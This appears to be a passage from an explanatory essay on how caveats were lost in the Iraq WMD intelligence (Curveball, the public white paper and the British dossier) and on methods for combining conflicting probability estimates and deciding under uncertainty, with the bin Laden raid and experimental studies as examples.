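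The President's Daily Brief was less careful. The White House would not let the Senate committee see it, but the WMD Commission read a selection of its articles on Iraq's weapons. Some had headlines more alarming than their text. Others cited several sources when nearly everything came from one, or used the exile group's source after the DIA had warned that he was a fabricator. The articles often gave no sign of how uncertain their judgements were.

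Repetition made the problem worse. If a reader asked a question about an article, the answer often came as another article, which other officials also received. Ten articles based on Curveball could look like ten separate pieces of evidence. The commission suspected that officials who had read such articles for months took the estimate's confidence levels to be higher than its authors intended.

### Briefings and speeches

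The strongest warning about Curveball came over lunch in early autumn 2002, when the head of the CIA division that dealt with the foreign intelligence service asked the service's representative for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative said that Curveball was crazy and might be a fabricator, but that the service would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment. The division chief says he told three CIA offices but thought the news was "no big deal" because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence for the mobile factories.

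On 19 December an assistant to the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, called a meeting to settle the matter. One of the division's managers argued that nobody had vetted Curveball, that his reporting had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had become less helpful once he had permission to stay in the country. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The assistant regarded the analyst as the expert on the case.

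The assistant's summary the next day began with the case for Curveball. He wrote that the agencies had found Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review" and listed five reasons. He then mentioned "legitimate questions" about Curveball's truthfulness and, further down, added that the foreign service might be losing faith in him. A busy reader would probably have come away reassured despite these doubts. The memo apparently went no further, since the assistant meant to use it to brief McLaughlin in person.

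In late January 2003 the CIA's station in the foreign service's country warned that no one had been able to verify Curveball's information, and advised headquarters to think very carefully before using it. On 3 February, two days before Powell's speech, the assistant asked the division to check with the station again, this time about where Curveball was and how people in that country would react to the speech. One worry was that Curveball might talk to the press.

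Meanwhile, Powell spent long sessions at CIA headquarters trying to remove weak claims from his speech. The table shows who had heard the doubts by the time he spoke, as far as the commission could establish.

| Who | Doubts they had heard by 5 February 2003 |
|---|---|
| CIA biological weapons analysts | Curveball's behaviour, the foreign services' doubts and the wall in the photographs |
| Most analysts at other agencies | Little or nothing from the CIA's cables |
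| McLaughlin's assistant | Both sides of the argument on 19 December |
| James Pavitt, head of CIA operations | The division's full concerns, according to one of its managers; Pavitt recalled only that Curveball was hard to handle |
| John McLaughlin | That Curveball might be a fabricator, according to the division chief; McLaughlin did not remember this |
| George Tenet | That the reporting had "problems", according to the division chief; Tenet denied it |
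| Colin Powell | None |

Everyone in the table had reasons to remember events in their own favour, and the commission did not try to decide who was right. It was confident that McLaughlin had heard the doubts in some form, though perhaps not in detail. It also noticed that the criticism became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the CIA.

The division chief knew that Curveball might be lying but did not know how much depended on him. Other officials did know, but said they had not heard that he might be lying. A warning about a source is easy to dismiss if it doesn't also say how much depends on him. McLaughlin's assistant later told the commission that without Curveball the biological case had one other human source, "but not much more". If that statement had appeared next to the warning that he might be a fabricator, readers would almost certainly have understood how much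 the doubt mattered.

Sometimes the person giving a briefing removes the bad news on purpose. Curlee was a junior analyst in Baghdad in March 2005 when a general ordered her out of her seat, sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and changed "minimal progress" to "progress". He told her to print the result because he would be speaking to the president in an hour, and she did. This is one person's recollection, published 21 years later, and she does not name the general. If it is accurate, no written standard for caveats would have helped, because the president had no way of knowing that the graph had existed.

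A decision-maker's own staff can also remove doubts. In June 2002 the CIA published a paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda that was deliberately "aggressive" in looking for links but warned of critical gaps in the evidence. A DIA analyst on loan to the Pentagon's policy office thought the CIA had collected excellent evidence and then played it down. She advised colleagues to read the paper "for content only" and ignore the CIA's interpretation. The head of the policy office sent her critique to the defence secretary and his deputy. She may have believed she was correcting excessive caution, but the CIA had explained in its interpretation how far to trust the reports.

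### The public versions

On 4 October 2002, three days after the agencies approved the classified estimate, the CIA's director published a white paper on the same subject. Congress voted to authorise war a week later. Members of Congress could read the classified version, but the public had only the white paper, which laid out the key judgements in almost the same way but with many fewer qualifications.

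| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge that" all its key parts are active | All its key parts are active |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500 | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Aluminium tubes | Energy named as disagreeing | "Some" specialists think they are for conventional weapons |
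| Drones | Probably for biological weapons; the Air Force disagrees | Probably for biological weapons, according to "most analysts" |
| A nuclear weapon within the decade | Probable; INR has an alternative view | Probable |

The white paper also added "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to the end of a sentence about Iraq's ability to deliver biological agents. In the classified version, the agencies expected such an attack only if Iraq's leaders feared for their survival, or possibly out of revenge.

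According to the officials responsible, much of this came from decisions about style and secrecy. Work on the paper had begun in May at the request of a White House committee, months before anyone asked for the estimate. The officer in charge told the drafter to avoid "we" because it was unclear whether the named author would be the intelligence agencies or the government as a whole. When officials later copied in the estimate's key judgements, they removed "we judge" and "we assess" without replacing them. The officer in charge thought the heading "key judgements" was enough. But a public paper on Iraq from 1998 had expressed doubt with almost no use of "we", through phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

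The officials left out the names of dissenting agencies for a different reason, fearing that Iraq would use rockets as a cover story if it learned that an American agency believed the rocket explanation. This reason was weak in the case of the tubes, since Iraq had already told inspectors about rockets with identical tubes. The omission also kept important information from readers. The Air Force had the main responsibility for analysing drones and Energy for nuclear technology, so the names would have shown that the experts on each subject disagreed with the majority.

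Governments also have a motive to drop caveats in public. Rovner argues that leaders who have committed themselves to a controversial policy want intelligence agencies to support it openly, because people assume the agencies know things nobody else does. A public paper full of doubts does little to support the policy.

The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002. An official review under Lord Butler concluded in July 2004 that the dossier had not made clear enough how limited the underlying intelligence was, although the Joint Intelligence Committee's classified assessments had contained warnings about this. The best-known example is the claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Intelligence officials took this to refer to battlefield munitions, but the dossier did not explain that, and readers could easily think it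 meant long-range missiles. The review found that the committee should not have used the claim without stating what it was thought to mean.

The dossier was more careful about the aluminium tubes. The Joint Intelligence Committee had judged that they would suit a centrifuge after some changes, but that no definitive intelligence linked them to a nuclear programme. The dossier included that caveat, so evidently a government making a public case for action could keep a qualification when it chose to.

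### Whether the caveats would have mattered

Some scholars doubt that better caveats would have prevented the war. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) concludes that the analysts made serious errors but that their inferences were not unreasonable. At several points, those inferences even explained the evidence better than the conclusions that turned out to be true. Better work would have made the assessments less certain without reversing them. Jervis doubts that any assessment faithful to the evidence would have led to a different decision.

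The history of the nuclear judgement supports this view, because the main doubts about the programme did reach the top and the administration still went to war. INR's dissent was in the president's summary, and the CIA told senior policymakers more than once that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, although it usually added that the rocket explanation was probably a cover story. Blaming the war on lost caveats leaves unexplained why the doubts that did get through had so little effect.

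Besides the president, members of Congress had to decide how to vote, other governments had to decide whether to join the invasion, and Powell had to decide what to tell the United Nations. Powell was already removing doubtful claims from his speech and would very probably have dropped Curveball's if he had known what the CIA's operations officers knew. The effect of a weaker speech is much harder to judge, because Bush might have gone ahead with fewer allies and less public support. The WMD Commission could not address this question because its mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence.

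Bush's decision in 2007 not to bomb the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar suggests that a clearly stated doubt can affect a decision when the leader is not yet committed to a course. The comparison with Iraq is imperfect, because Bush had not spent months arguing for an attack on Syria and had already seen what happened in Iraq.

Clearer caveats could also have prompted someone to look for better evidence. When United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, the foreign service was still refusing to let Americans question Curveball. A president who knew that nearly the whole case for mobile factories depended on him could have pressed that government to allow an interview. The CIA finally interviewed Curveball in March 2004. Its officers asked about the wall in the satellite photographs, which he could not explain, and two months later the agency withdrew his reports.

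## How conflicting estimates can be combined and acted on

Suppose the doubts do reach the minister. The foreign intelligence service now puts the chance that the plant across the border makes nerve agent at 90 percent, and military intelligence puts it at 40 percent. If either agency has a known record of overconfidence or excessive caution, the minister should correct for that first. The minister must then work out what the two figures together imply, and decide whether to act or wait.

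### Three ways to combine two estimates

The simplest method is to average the two figures, which gives 65 percent. This is right if one of them must apply and nobody knows which. Suppose both agencies would say 90 percent if they knew the defector was honest and 40 percent if they knew he was lying. If he is as likely to be honest as not, the chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65 percent. If he is twice as likely to be honest as to be lying, the chance is 73 percent. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that a weighted average is exact in such cases but can be badly wrong in others.

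The other two methods use odds, the chance that a statement is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 90 percent means odds of 9, and 40 percent means odds of about 0.67. To average the estimates in log-odds, the minister multiplies these odds and takes the square root. The result is √6, or about 2.45, which is a probability of 71 percent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this is a natural average because the logarithm of the odds measures the strength of evidence, so the result is what an expert with evidence of average strength would say.

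If the minister multiplies the odds without taking the root, the result is 6 to 1, or 86 percent. This is right if both agencies started from even odds and their evidence is independent. The 40 percent estimate barely reduces the other agency's 90 because, from a starting point of 50, 40 percent reflects only weak evidence against nerve agent, while 90 reflects strong evidence for it.

| Method | Result for 90% and 40% | When it fits |
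|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65% | One of the figures applies, and each is equally likely to be the right one |
| Average in log-odds | 71% | The agencies have the same evidence but read it differently |
| Multiplied odds | 86% | The agencies have independent evidence and started from even odds |

The starting point matters a great deal when the evidence is independent. If both agencies would have given a probability π before seeing any evidence, and their odds are now o₁ and o₂, then:

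combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

At even odds the last part equals 1 and drops out. But if only one plant of this kind in ten makes nerve agent, military intelligence's evidence has raised the chance from 10 percent to 40. Its estimate therefore supports the other agency's, although it looks like a dissent, and the combined probability is 98 percent, higher than either agency's figure.

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes two analysts who start from a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 percent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40. Each analyst would presumably give a higher figure after hearing what the other knows, so a reader who settles on the average of 35 percent is likely to underestimate the risk.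 If the two discoveries are independent, Bayes' rule gives 84 percent.

In their survey *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that plain averaging is defensible as a fair procedure but not as the best reading of the evidence. That is too harsh for cases like the defector's honesty, where the average is exactly right. But they correctly point out that the result can depend on whether the averaging is done before or after new evidence is considered. Suppose an inspector's report then quadruples the odds of nerve agent. If the minister averages the agencies' estimates and then takes the report into account, the result is 88 percent. If each agency takes it into account before the minister averages, the result is 85 percent. An official could therefore shift the result by choosing when to release the report. The log-odds average gives 91 percent either way.

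### Why shared sources matter

If the agencies share a source, multiplying their odds counts that source twice. Suppose both start from even odds and both have the defector's account, which alone would raise the odds to 4. The foreign service also has intercepted calls, which raise its odds to 9, while military intelligence has photographs, which lower its odds to 0.67. Multiplying the agencies' odds gives 6, as before, but this includes the factor of 4 from the defector's account twice. Dividing by 4 to correct this gives odds of 1.5, or 60 percent, which is lower than even the plain average.

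Treating repeated reports from one source as independent quickly inflates the odds. If ten reports each seem to justify odds of 4 to 1, multiplying them gives odds of more than a million to 1. If all ten came from one man, as most of the detail on Iraq's mobile factories did, the odds should still be 4 to 1.

No standard correction can replace knowing which evidence the agencies have in common. Tammet and colleagues simulated pairs of sources that shared one observation and each had another of their own, and tried various weights on the sources' log-odds. Some error remained at every weight, because the right adjustment depended on what the observations showed in each case.

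Organisers of forecasting tournaments often move the average forecast further from 50 percent, and this has improved scores. It works because forecasters usually know different things, and *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that the plain average of their forecasts is then underconfident. But the more information the forecasters share, the smaller the adjustment should be, according to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), and sometimes the average should move towards 50 percent instead. Intelligence agencies share many sources, so a minister who adjusted their average estimate as the tournaments do could easily become too certain. Asking which reports the agencies have in common is more useful than counting how many agencies agree.

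### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes two measures that show whether a probability of 50 percent reflects conflicting evidence or a lack of evidence. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them represents ignorance.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three sides hidden. One visible side has a star and two are blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might each have one too. Someone who had to give a probability might say 1/3, the share of visible sides that have a star.

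The brief is about the risk of an AI catastrophe, which a group of sceptics put at 0.1 percent and a more worried group at 25 percent. Lohn points out that both groups could assign catastrophe the same belief, 0.0005. They would then differ only in how much evidence they saw against it and how much they thought was unknown.

These measures can also handle contradictory witnesses. In another of Lohn's examples, Mrs Peacock, who is 80 percent reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder, while Miss Scarlett, who is 75 percent reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If a witness is unreliable, the jury learns nothing from her testimony, not even that the person she accused is innocent. If there was only one killer, the two witnesses cannot both be reliable. Dempster's rule, a common way to combine such evidence when one witness's reliability has no bearing on the other's, discards that case and scales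 up the probabilities of the remaining cases so that they add up to 1.

| Case | Weight before | Weight after Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both witnesses are reliable | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | Impossible |
| Only Peacock is reliable, so Mustard is guilty | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Only Scarlett is reliable, so Plum is guilty | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375 |
| Neither is reliable, so the jury has learned nothing | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125 |

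Belief in Mustard's guilt is therefore 0.5. Its plausibility is 0.625, because the 0.125 of ignorance might also count against him.

Dempster's rule discards 60 percent of the original weight in the example above, and nearly all of it in extreme cases. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to software for these calculations, describes the standard objection to using the rule when conflict is high. One doctor gives a patient a 99 percent chance of meningitis and a 1 percent chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99 percent chance of concussion and a 1 percent chance of a tumour. The rule makes the tumour certain because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow, although both thought it very unlikely.

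Defenders of the rule blame how the problem is set up, and *Zadeh Example* gets a realistic answer from the rule by modelling the case differently. A simple remedy is to allow for the chance that a doctor is wrong. If each doctor is only 90 percent reliable, the rule gives meningitis and concussion about 47 percent each, the tumour 1 percent and ignorance 5 percent. Yager's rule, which Lohn also describes, instead treats conflict as ignorance. For the murder, it gives Mustard's guilt a belief of 0.2 and a plausibility of 0.85. That seems the better answer if the contradiction makes the jury wonder whether it has misjudged both witnesses.

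A minister needs a single figure to act on, even when sources disagree. Suppose a defector who is 80 percent reliable says that a plant makes nerve agent, and an engineer who is 75 percent reliable says that it does not. Dempster's rule gives the defector's claim a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 0.625. The gap of 0.125 is the weight that the evidence assigns to neither claim, and splitting it equally between the two gives a 56 percent probability that the plant makes nerve agent.

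Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that any range of probabilities is equivalent to a single figure for someone who has to decide now. If a person picks at random between two urns of 100 marbles, one with 40 red marbles and the other with 80, the chance of drawing red is 60 percent. In the same way, someone who knows only that a probability is between 40 and 80 percent should act as if it were 60. If they are right, the amount of ignorance matters mainly because it suggests that more evidence might help, though that evidence may be impossible to get. Lohn also accepts that experts may judge belief and plausibility no more accurately than probability.

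### When a disagreement changes the decision

The minister may not need to settle the dispute at all. Let p be the probability of the threat, C the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would avert. If the minister does nothing, the expected loss is p × L. If the minister acts, the cost is C whether or not the threat is real. Acting is therefore better when:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

The ratio C / L is the *decision threshold*. Suppose gas masks for the nearest town cost 20 million and would prevent harm that the government values at 100 million. The threshold is then 20 percent. Both agencies' estimates are above it, so the minister can buy the masks without deciding which estimate is right.

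Evacuating the town temporarily would cost 50 million and prevent the same harm, so its threshold is 50 percent. This time the disagreement affects the decision, because the foreign service's estimate of 90 percent supports evacuation and military intelligence's 40 percent does not. All three ways of combining the estimates still favour evacuation. Tammet and colleagues prove that the three results always fall on the same side of 50 percent, provided that the agencies started from even odds.

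At other thresholds, the choice of method can determine whether to evacuate. If evacuation cost 75 million, it would be justified only if the odds were multiplied. In a simulation with independent evidence and a threshold of 20 percent, decisions based on the plain average led to about 10 percent more avoidable expense than decisions based on multiplied odds.

The threshold for acting should be higher when a needless action would do more harm. If A is the extra harm from acting when there is no threat, and M is the extra harm from failing to act when there is one, the threshold is A / (A + M). If bombing a harmless plant would be four times as bad as leaving a nerve-agent plant alone, the minister should bomb only if the chance of nerve agent is above 80 percent. The plain average of 65 percent would justify masks and an evacuation, but not bombing.

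People make two predictable mistakes in this calculation. Friedman and Zeckhauser call it *consequence neglect* when people dismiss a disaster as unlikely without considering how bad it would be, and *probability neglect* when they prepare for a terrible one without asking how likely it is. An inexpensive precaution against great harm can be worth taking even when the harm is unlikely, which is also an argument for adding safeguards to an AI system before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

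Analysts should not build caution into their probability estimates. If they raise an estimate from 40 to 60 percent to be safe, and a minister then sets a low threshold for acting for the same reason, the government has allowed for the same danger twice.

### Waiting and false alarms

The minister can also wait for better evidence. Suppose there is a 65 percent probability that the nerve-agent plant is real, and evacuating now costs 50 million. If an inspector could first settle the question, the government would evacuate only if it had to, at an expected cost of 0.65 × 50, or 32.5 million. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than the 17.5 million it would save. That cost includes the risk that the town is harmed before the inspector reports. If a real plant had more than about a 54 percent chance of causing the harm in that time, the minister should evacuate now.

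New evidence helps only if it might change the decision. An inspector who could move the estimate only to 60 or 70 percent would be no use, because the minister would evacuate at either figure. For the gas masks, even an inspector who could settle the question would save only 7 million on average.

With a low threshold, most precautions will prove unnecessary. If a government acts whenever it sees a 25 percent chance of attack, three out of four such warnings will be false alarms, even if the analysts are perfectly calibrated. False alarms can make readers doubt later warnings, a harm the simple formula leaves out.

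Suppose a minister does not know whether a warning unit is careful, with half its warnings right, or careless, with only one in ten right. If both seem equally likely, the first warning has a 30 percent chance of being right. After three false alarms in a row, the minister should think the unit is probably careless, and the fourth warning has only a 16 percent chance of being right. A minister who acts only on warnings with at least a 20 percent chance of being right would act on the first and ignore the fourth. This is a reasonable response to the evidence, but a careful unit would still give three false alarms in a row one time in eight.

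The government should therefore count some of this lost trust as a harm of acting, which slightly raises the threshold for action. Analysts can limit the loss of trust by stating a probability with each warning. If only one of four warnings is followed by an attack, a minister has reason to lose trust in analysts who said each time that an attack was coming, but not in analysts who put the chance at 25 percent each time.

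### The bin Laden raid

In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to raid Osama bin Laden's suspected compound in Abbottabad. Intelligence officers had found it by following a man they believed to be bin Laden's former courier, who had said on the phone that he was with the same people as before. He could have meant that he was working for al-Qaeda again, or the officers could have misread the remark. The compound might also have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

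According to the accounts that Friedman and Zeckhauser draw on, most of Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at about 80 percent. The CIA team leader put it at 95 percent and Michael Morell at 60, while some estimates were as low as 40 or 30. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50-50. In a television interview a week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation" (WUSF, 2014).

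Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama's figure was too low given the advice he received. The simple average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent is 69 percent. They suspect he gave the low estimates too much weight, either out of caution or because people tend to fall back on 50-50 when a question is complicated. They think the 40 percent estimate should have counted for less because it came from a red team whose job was to doubt the evidence. Without it, the average is 78 percent.

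Averaging is reasonable here because Obama's advisers were mostly judging the same evidence. Averaging their log-odds gives about 75 percent, close to the plain average. Multiplying their odds would give 99 percent, because it would count the evidence about the courier and the compound four times.

Other answers besides the plain average are also defensible. The team leader's 95 percent also deserves some discount, since people who have spent years on a search may be too ready to believe they have succeeded. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that the leader may have given a high figure to offset the low ones expected from others. Leaving out both the 40 and the 95 gives 70 percent. To reach 50, Obama would have had to trust the sceptics much more than the rest. He might have had reason to, given what Morell had learned from the mistakes over Iraq.

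Friedman and Zeckhauser mainly object that Obama had to weigh the estimates himself, when the analysts knew the evidence and each other's habits much better than he did. The analysts should have made sure they all had the same information, argued over whose estimate was most credible, and given him one probability and a statement of how much it might change. One of them could have judged the others' estimates instead of giving one.

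A single figure would have been clearer, but it might have hidden the reason for the disagreement. Obama learned about Morell's experience with Iraq because he heard two different numbers and asked why they differed. In their later work on confidence, Friedman and Zeckhauser themselves treated the range of reasonable opinion as information leaders should have. The analysts could have told Obama that the chance was about 70 percent and that the lower estimates came from people who distrusted circumstantial evidence.

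The confusion probably did not change the decision. Obama ordered the raid although he thought the chance that bin Laden was there was only about even, so he would have made the same choice at 69 percent. The confusion would have mattered if he had considered the raid worthwhile only above 60 percent. Bin Laden was in the compound, but this does not show that 95 percent was the best estimate from the evidence at the time.

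Obama also had to decide whether to wait, and the probability alone was not enough to decide that. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe three situations that all start at 70 percent but differ in what analysts might learn within a month. The last column of the table adds an illustration, which assumes that a raid brings a loss of 50 units whether or not bin Laden is there and a gain of 100 if he is, so the threshold for raiding is a 50 percent probability that he is there.

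| Possible estimates after a month | Average gain from waiting, before the cost of delay |
|---|---|
| 60, 70 or 80%, each equally likely | 0 |
| 0% (5% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 80% (75% chance) | 2.5 |
| 0% (15% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 100% (35% chance) | 7.5 |

The possible estimates in each row must average 70 percent, because if the analysts expected their estimate to rise, they should already have raised it. In the top row, Obama would order the raid whatever he learned, so he would gain nothing by waiting. In the bottom row, waiting would give him a 15 percent chance of avoiding a pointless raid.

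Obama's situation in April 2011 was probably closest to the top row, because the agencies had run out of practical ways to learn more.

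## How officials react to conflicting and imprecise advice

Two agencies assessing the chemical plant might agree that the chance of nerve agent is between 30 and 70 percent, or one might say 30 percent and the other 70. Researchers call the first case *imprecision* or *ambiguity* and the second *conflict*. Smithson (2015) points out in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* that a single message can create ambiguity, but conflict takes at least two. People often react to them differently, mainly because conflict makes them doubt the experts themselves more than ambiguity does.

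### Disagreement and trust

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reported three studies in which people compared messages from equally believable sources. They generally preferred two sources that agreed on something vague to two that disagreed, even when both pairs conveyed the same information. They also thought the disagreeing sources less credible. Smithson suggests that disagreement makes people suspect the sources and puts them in the awkward position of having to disagree with at least one source.

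The preference for agreement almost disappeared when the outcome was bad, and people preferred conflict when a bad outcome was very likely. Perhaps they liked that one source gave them some hope. But they still rated the disagreeing sources as less credible. Threat assessments are about bad outcomes, so a minister may not mind when two agencies disagree but may still trust both of them less for it.

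Later experiments with larger samples found the same preference. Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, asked 470 North American adults to imagine running an art gallery that had inherited collections of 20 works, some of them possibly fakes. In one pair of experts, both might say that between 8 and 12 works were genuine, while in another pair one might say 8 and the other 12. When participants chose which pair to hire again, 65 percent of their choices favoured the pair that agreed on a range. The figure fell to 57 percent when participants could see the experts' verdict on each work. People may therefore mind disagreement a little less when they can see where the experts disagree.

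Participants also estimated how many works were genuine. They chose the lowest number in the range in 30 percent of cases when the experts were unsure and in 34 percent when the experts disagreed, so both kinds of doubt made people cautious to a similar degree. People also preferred experts who had reached clear verdicts. More than 80 percent of choices favoured such a pair, whether the other pair was unsure or disagreed.

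In a second study, 556 adults compared weather forecasting companies. Some companies occasionally said that no clear forecast was possible, and others occasionally said that their models disagreed. Participants preferred the unsure company to the one with disagreeing models by odds of more than 4 to 1. After seeing the actual weather, they also tended to judge the unsure company more accurate, although both kinds of company had the same record by design.

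Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, investigated why conflicting advice puts people off. In their first experiment, 100 American and British adults read estimates by two bloggers on matters such as whether a new medicine worked. The bloggers either agreed on a range of 30 to 70 percent or gave 30 and 70 percent separately. Participants found the disagreeing bloggers less credible and were less keen on the medicine or other option. When the researchers offset the loss of credibility in a later experiment, disagreement weakened people's preferences less. A minister might also react better to a split between agencies if someone explained why both were competent and how they had come to differ. But disagreement may harm an established agency less than a blogger, who has no reputation to fall back on.

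### What insurers charged

Insurers work with uncertain losses, which makes them a better comparison for officials than members of the public. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 US insurers, most of them actuaries, to price cover for homes that might suffer $100,000 of damage from a fire, flood or hurricane. Two risk-modelling firms estimated the annual probability of damage. They either agreed on 1 percent, agreed on a range of 0.5 to 2 percent, or disagreed, with one saying 0.5 percent and the other 2 percent. Each insurer priced three of the nine combinations of hazard and advice. The table gives the average annual premium for a one-year contract (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers).

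| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5–2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Overall, the insurers wanted 25 percent more for the vague range than for the known risk, and 30 percent more when the firms disagreed. The difference between these surcharges was not statistically significant. The insurers wanted 8.5 percent more for disagreement than for vagueness when covering floods and 13.9 percent more when covering hurricanes, but neither difference was significant. For fires, they wanted 8.3 percent less for disagreement, which was just significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that insurers charge more when the probability is uncertain, but not that they generally dislike conflict more than imprecision.

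Much of the surcharge may come from insurers averaging the estimates. The simple average of 0.5 and 2 percent is 1.25 percent, so an insurer who uses it expects to lose $1,250 per home instead of $1,000, which alone would justify a 25 percent higher premium. Cabantous and colleagues allowed for this in a second analysis and still found a surcharge, but they used an expected loss of $1,125, which is too low. With $1,250, the average margin above the expected loss is $857 for the vague range and $823 for disagreement, compared with $632 for the known risk. Insurers therefore still seem to dislike uncertainty to some degree, though a few high answers can distort these averages.

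Whether disagreement lowered the insurers' opinions of the modelling firms depended on the hazard. When the firms disagreed about fires, 52 percent of the insurers rejected the statement that both firms had done their work very well, compared with 8 percent when the firms agreed on an estimate of 1 percent. For floods and hurricanes, disagreement made no significant difference to this answer. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so they probably expect competent firms to reach the same figure. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, a study of how people use climate projections, similarly says that people can attribute a disagreement either to the experts' incompetence or bias or to the difficulty of the subject.

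A minister who thinks that satellites and spies should reveal what a factory makes will probably blame the agencies for disagreeing, while one who knows how similar pesticide and nerve-agent plants look may put the disagreement down to the difficulty of the question. Blaming the agencies does not necessarily make officials more cautious. The insurers thought least of disagreeing firms when the risk was fire, but fire was also the risk for which they charged less when firms disagreed than when firms were vague.

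### When one expert is certain

Disagreement can make people less cautious if one side claims to be certain. In Paris, 61 engineering students made a series of choices about an imaginary loss of €1,000. On average, they would have accepted a sure loss of €146 to avoid a known 10 percent chance of losing the money. They would have accepted a sure loss of €221 if two experts agreed that the chance was between 0 and 20 percent, but only €102 if one expert said 0 and the other said 20 percent.

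Most likely, the expert who ruled out the loss sounded more certain than the other and so got more weight. Students in Rotterdam showed the same difference in their reactions to conflicting and imprecise advice at low probabilities. Disagreement may have had no such effect in the insurance experiment because neither firm claimed certainty.

This could be dangerous in a threat assessment. Suppose one agency says there is no chance that the plant makes nerve agent and another says the chance is 20 percent. A minister who reacts as the students did will give the certain agency extra trust, and will prepare less than if both had said "somewhere between 0 and 20 percent". Yet a claim of certainty is a poor reason for extra trust, since the officials Friedman surveyed were often wrong when they claimed to be certain.

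### How far new evidence moves people

Decision-makers usually have an opinion before an assessment arrives. Bayes' rule implies how far they should change it. For a quantity such as the plant's yearly output, the rule takes a simple form if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, or bell curve:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new figure − old estimate)

k = variance of old estimate / (variance of old estimate + variance of new figure)

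The variance is the square of the standard deviation and measures how uncertain each figure is. Suppose the minister believes the plant can make 100 tonnes a year, with a standard deviation of 20, and receives a report with an estimate of 160. If the report's standard deviation is also 20, k is 400 / (400 + 400), or 0.5, and the minister should revise the estimate to 130 tonnes. If the report's standard deviation is 40, k falls to 0.2, and the minister should revise the estimate only to 112. Someone who ignores how precise the report is will revise the estimate by the same amount in both cases.

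Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether people follow this rule. They recruited 400 people, mostly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21 percent were policymakers, such as programme officers and middle-ranking ministry staff. The rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school meals or cash transfer programme on enrolment. They then saw imaginary study results that were better or worse than they had expected. The results came with a narrow confidence interval (a range that shows statistical uncertainty), a wide one or none. Participants then assigned their probabilities again.

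The odds that participants revised their estimates more than halfway towards a new result were about twice as high when the result was better than expected. Participants also seemed to give too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the test. The answers were noisy. All of the revised estimates should have lain between the old estimate and the new result, but only 55 percent did. The rest overshot the result or moved away from it.

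Vivalt and Coville simulated how much these errors could matter for a typical participant who reads six studies. This person would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while someone who followed Bayes' rule would expect 4.1. The range the participant was 95 percent sure of would be 2.2 points wide, 31 percent narrower than the 3.2 points under Bayes' rule. Nobody in the experiment read six studies, so these numbers depend on the model.

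The policymakers were not significantly more biased than the aid staff or researchers, but the experiment included only about 84 policymakers and could have missed a modest difference. Compared with the researchers, they initially expected more from the programmes and were more confident in those expectations, despite knowing less about the evidence.

In another part of the experiment, 308 participants divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice would be carried out. Wide confidence intervals reduced the share for cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points and raised the share for research by 5.7 points. So participants did notice imprecision when spending money, and sensibly put more of it into research that could reduce that imprecision.

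Vivalt and Coville then looked for a better way to describe precision. They gave 877 online workers tokens to bid for study results that could help them win a bonus. The table compares the average bids for the most and least precise studies with what someone following Bayes' rule would have bid.

| How participants learned of the precision | Bid for the most precise study | Bid for the least precise study |
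|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 39.8 | 4.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |

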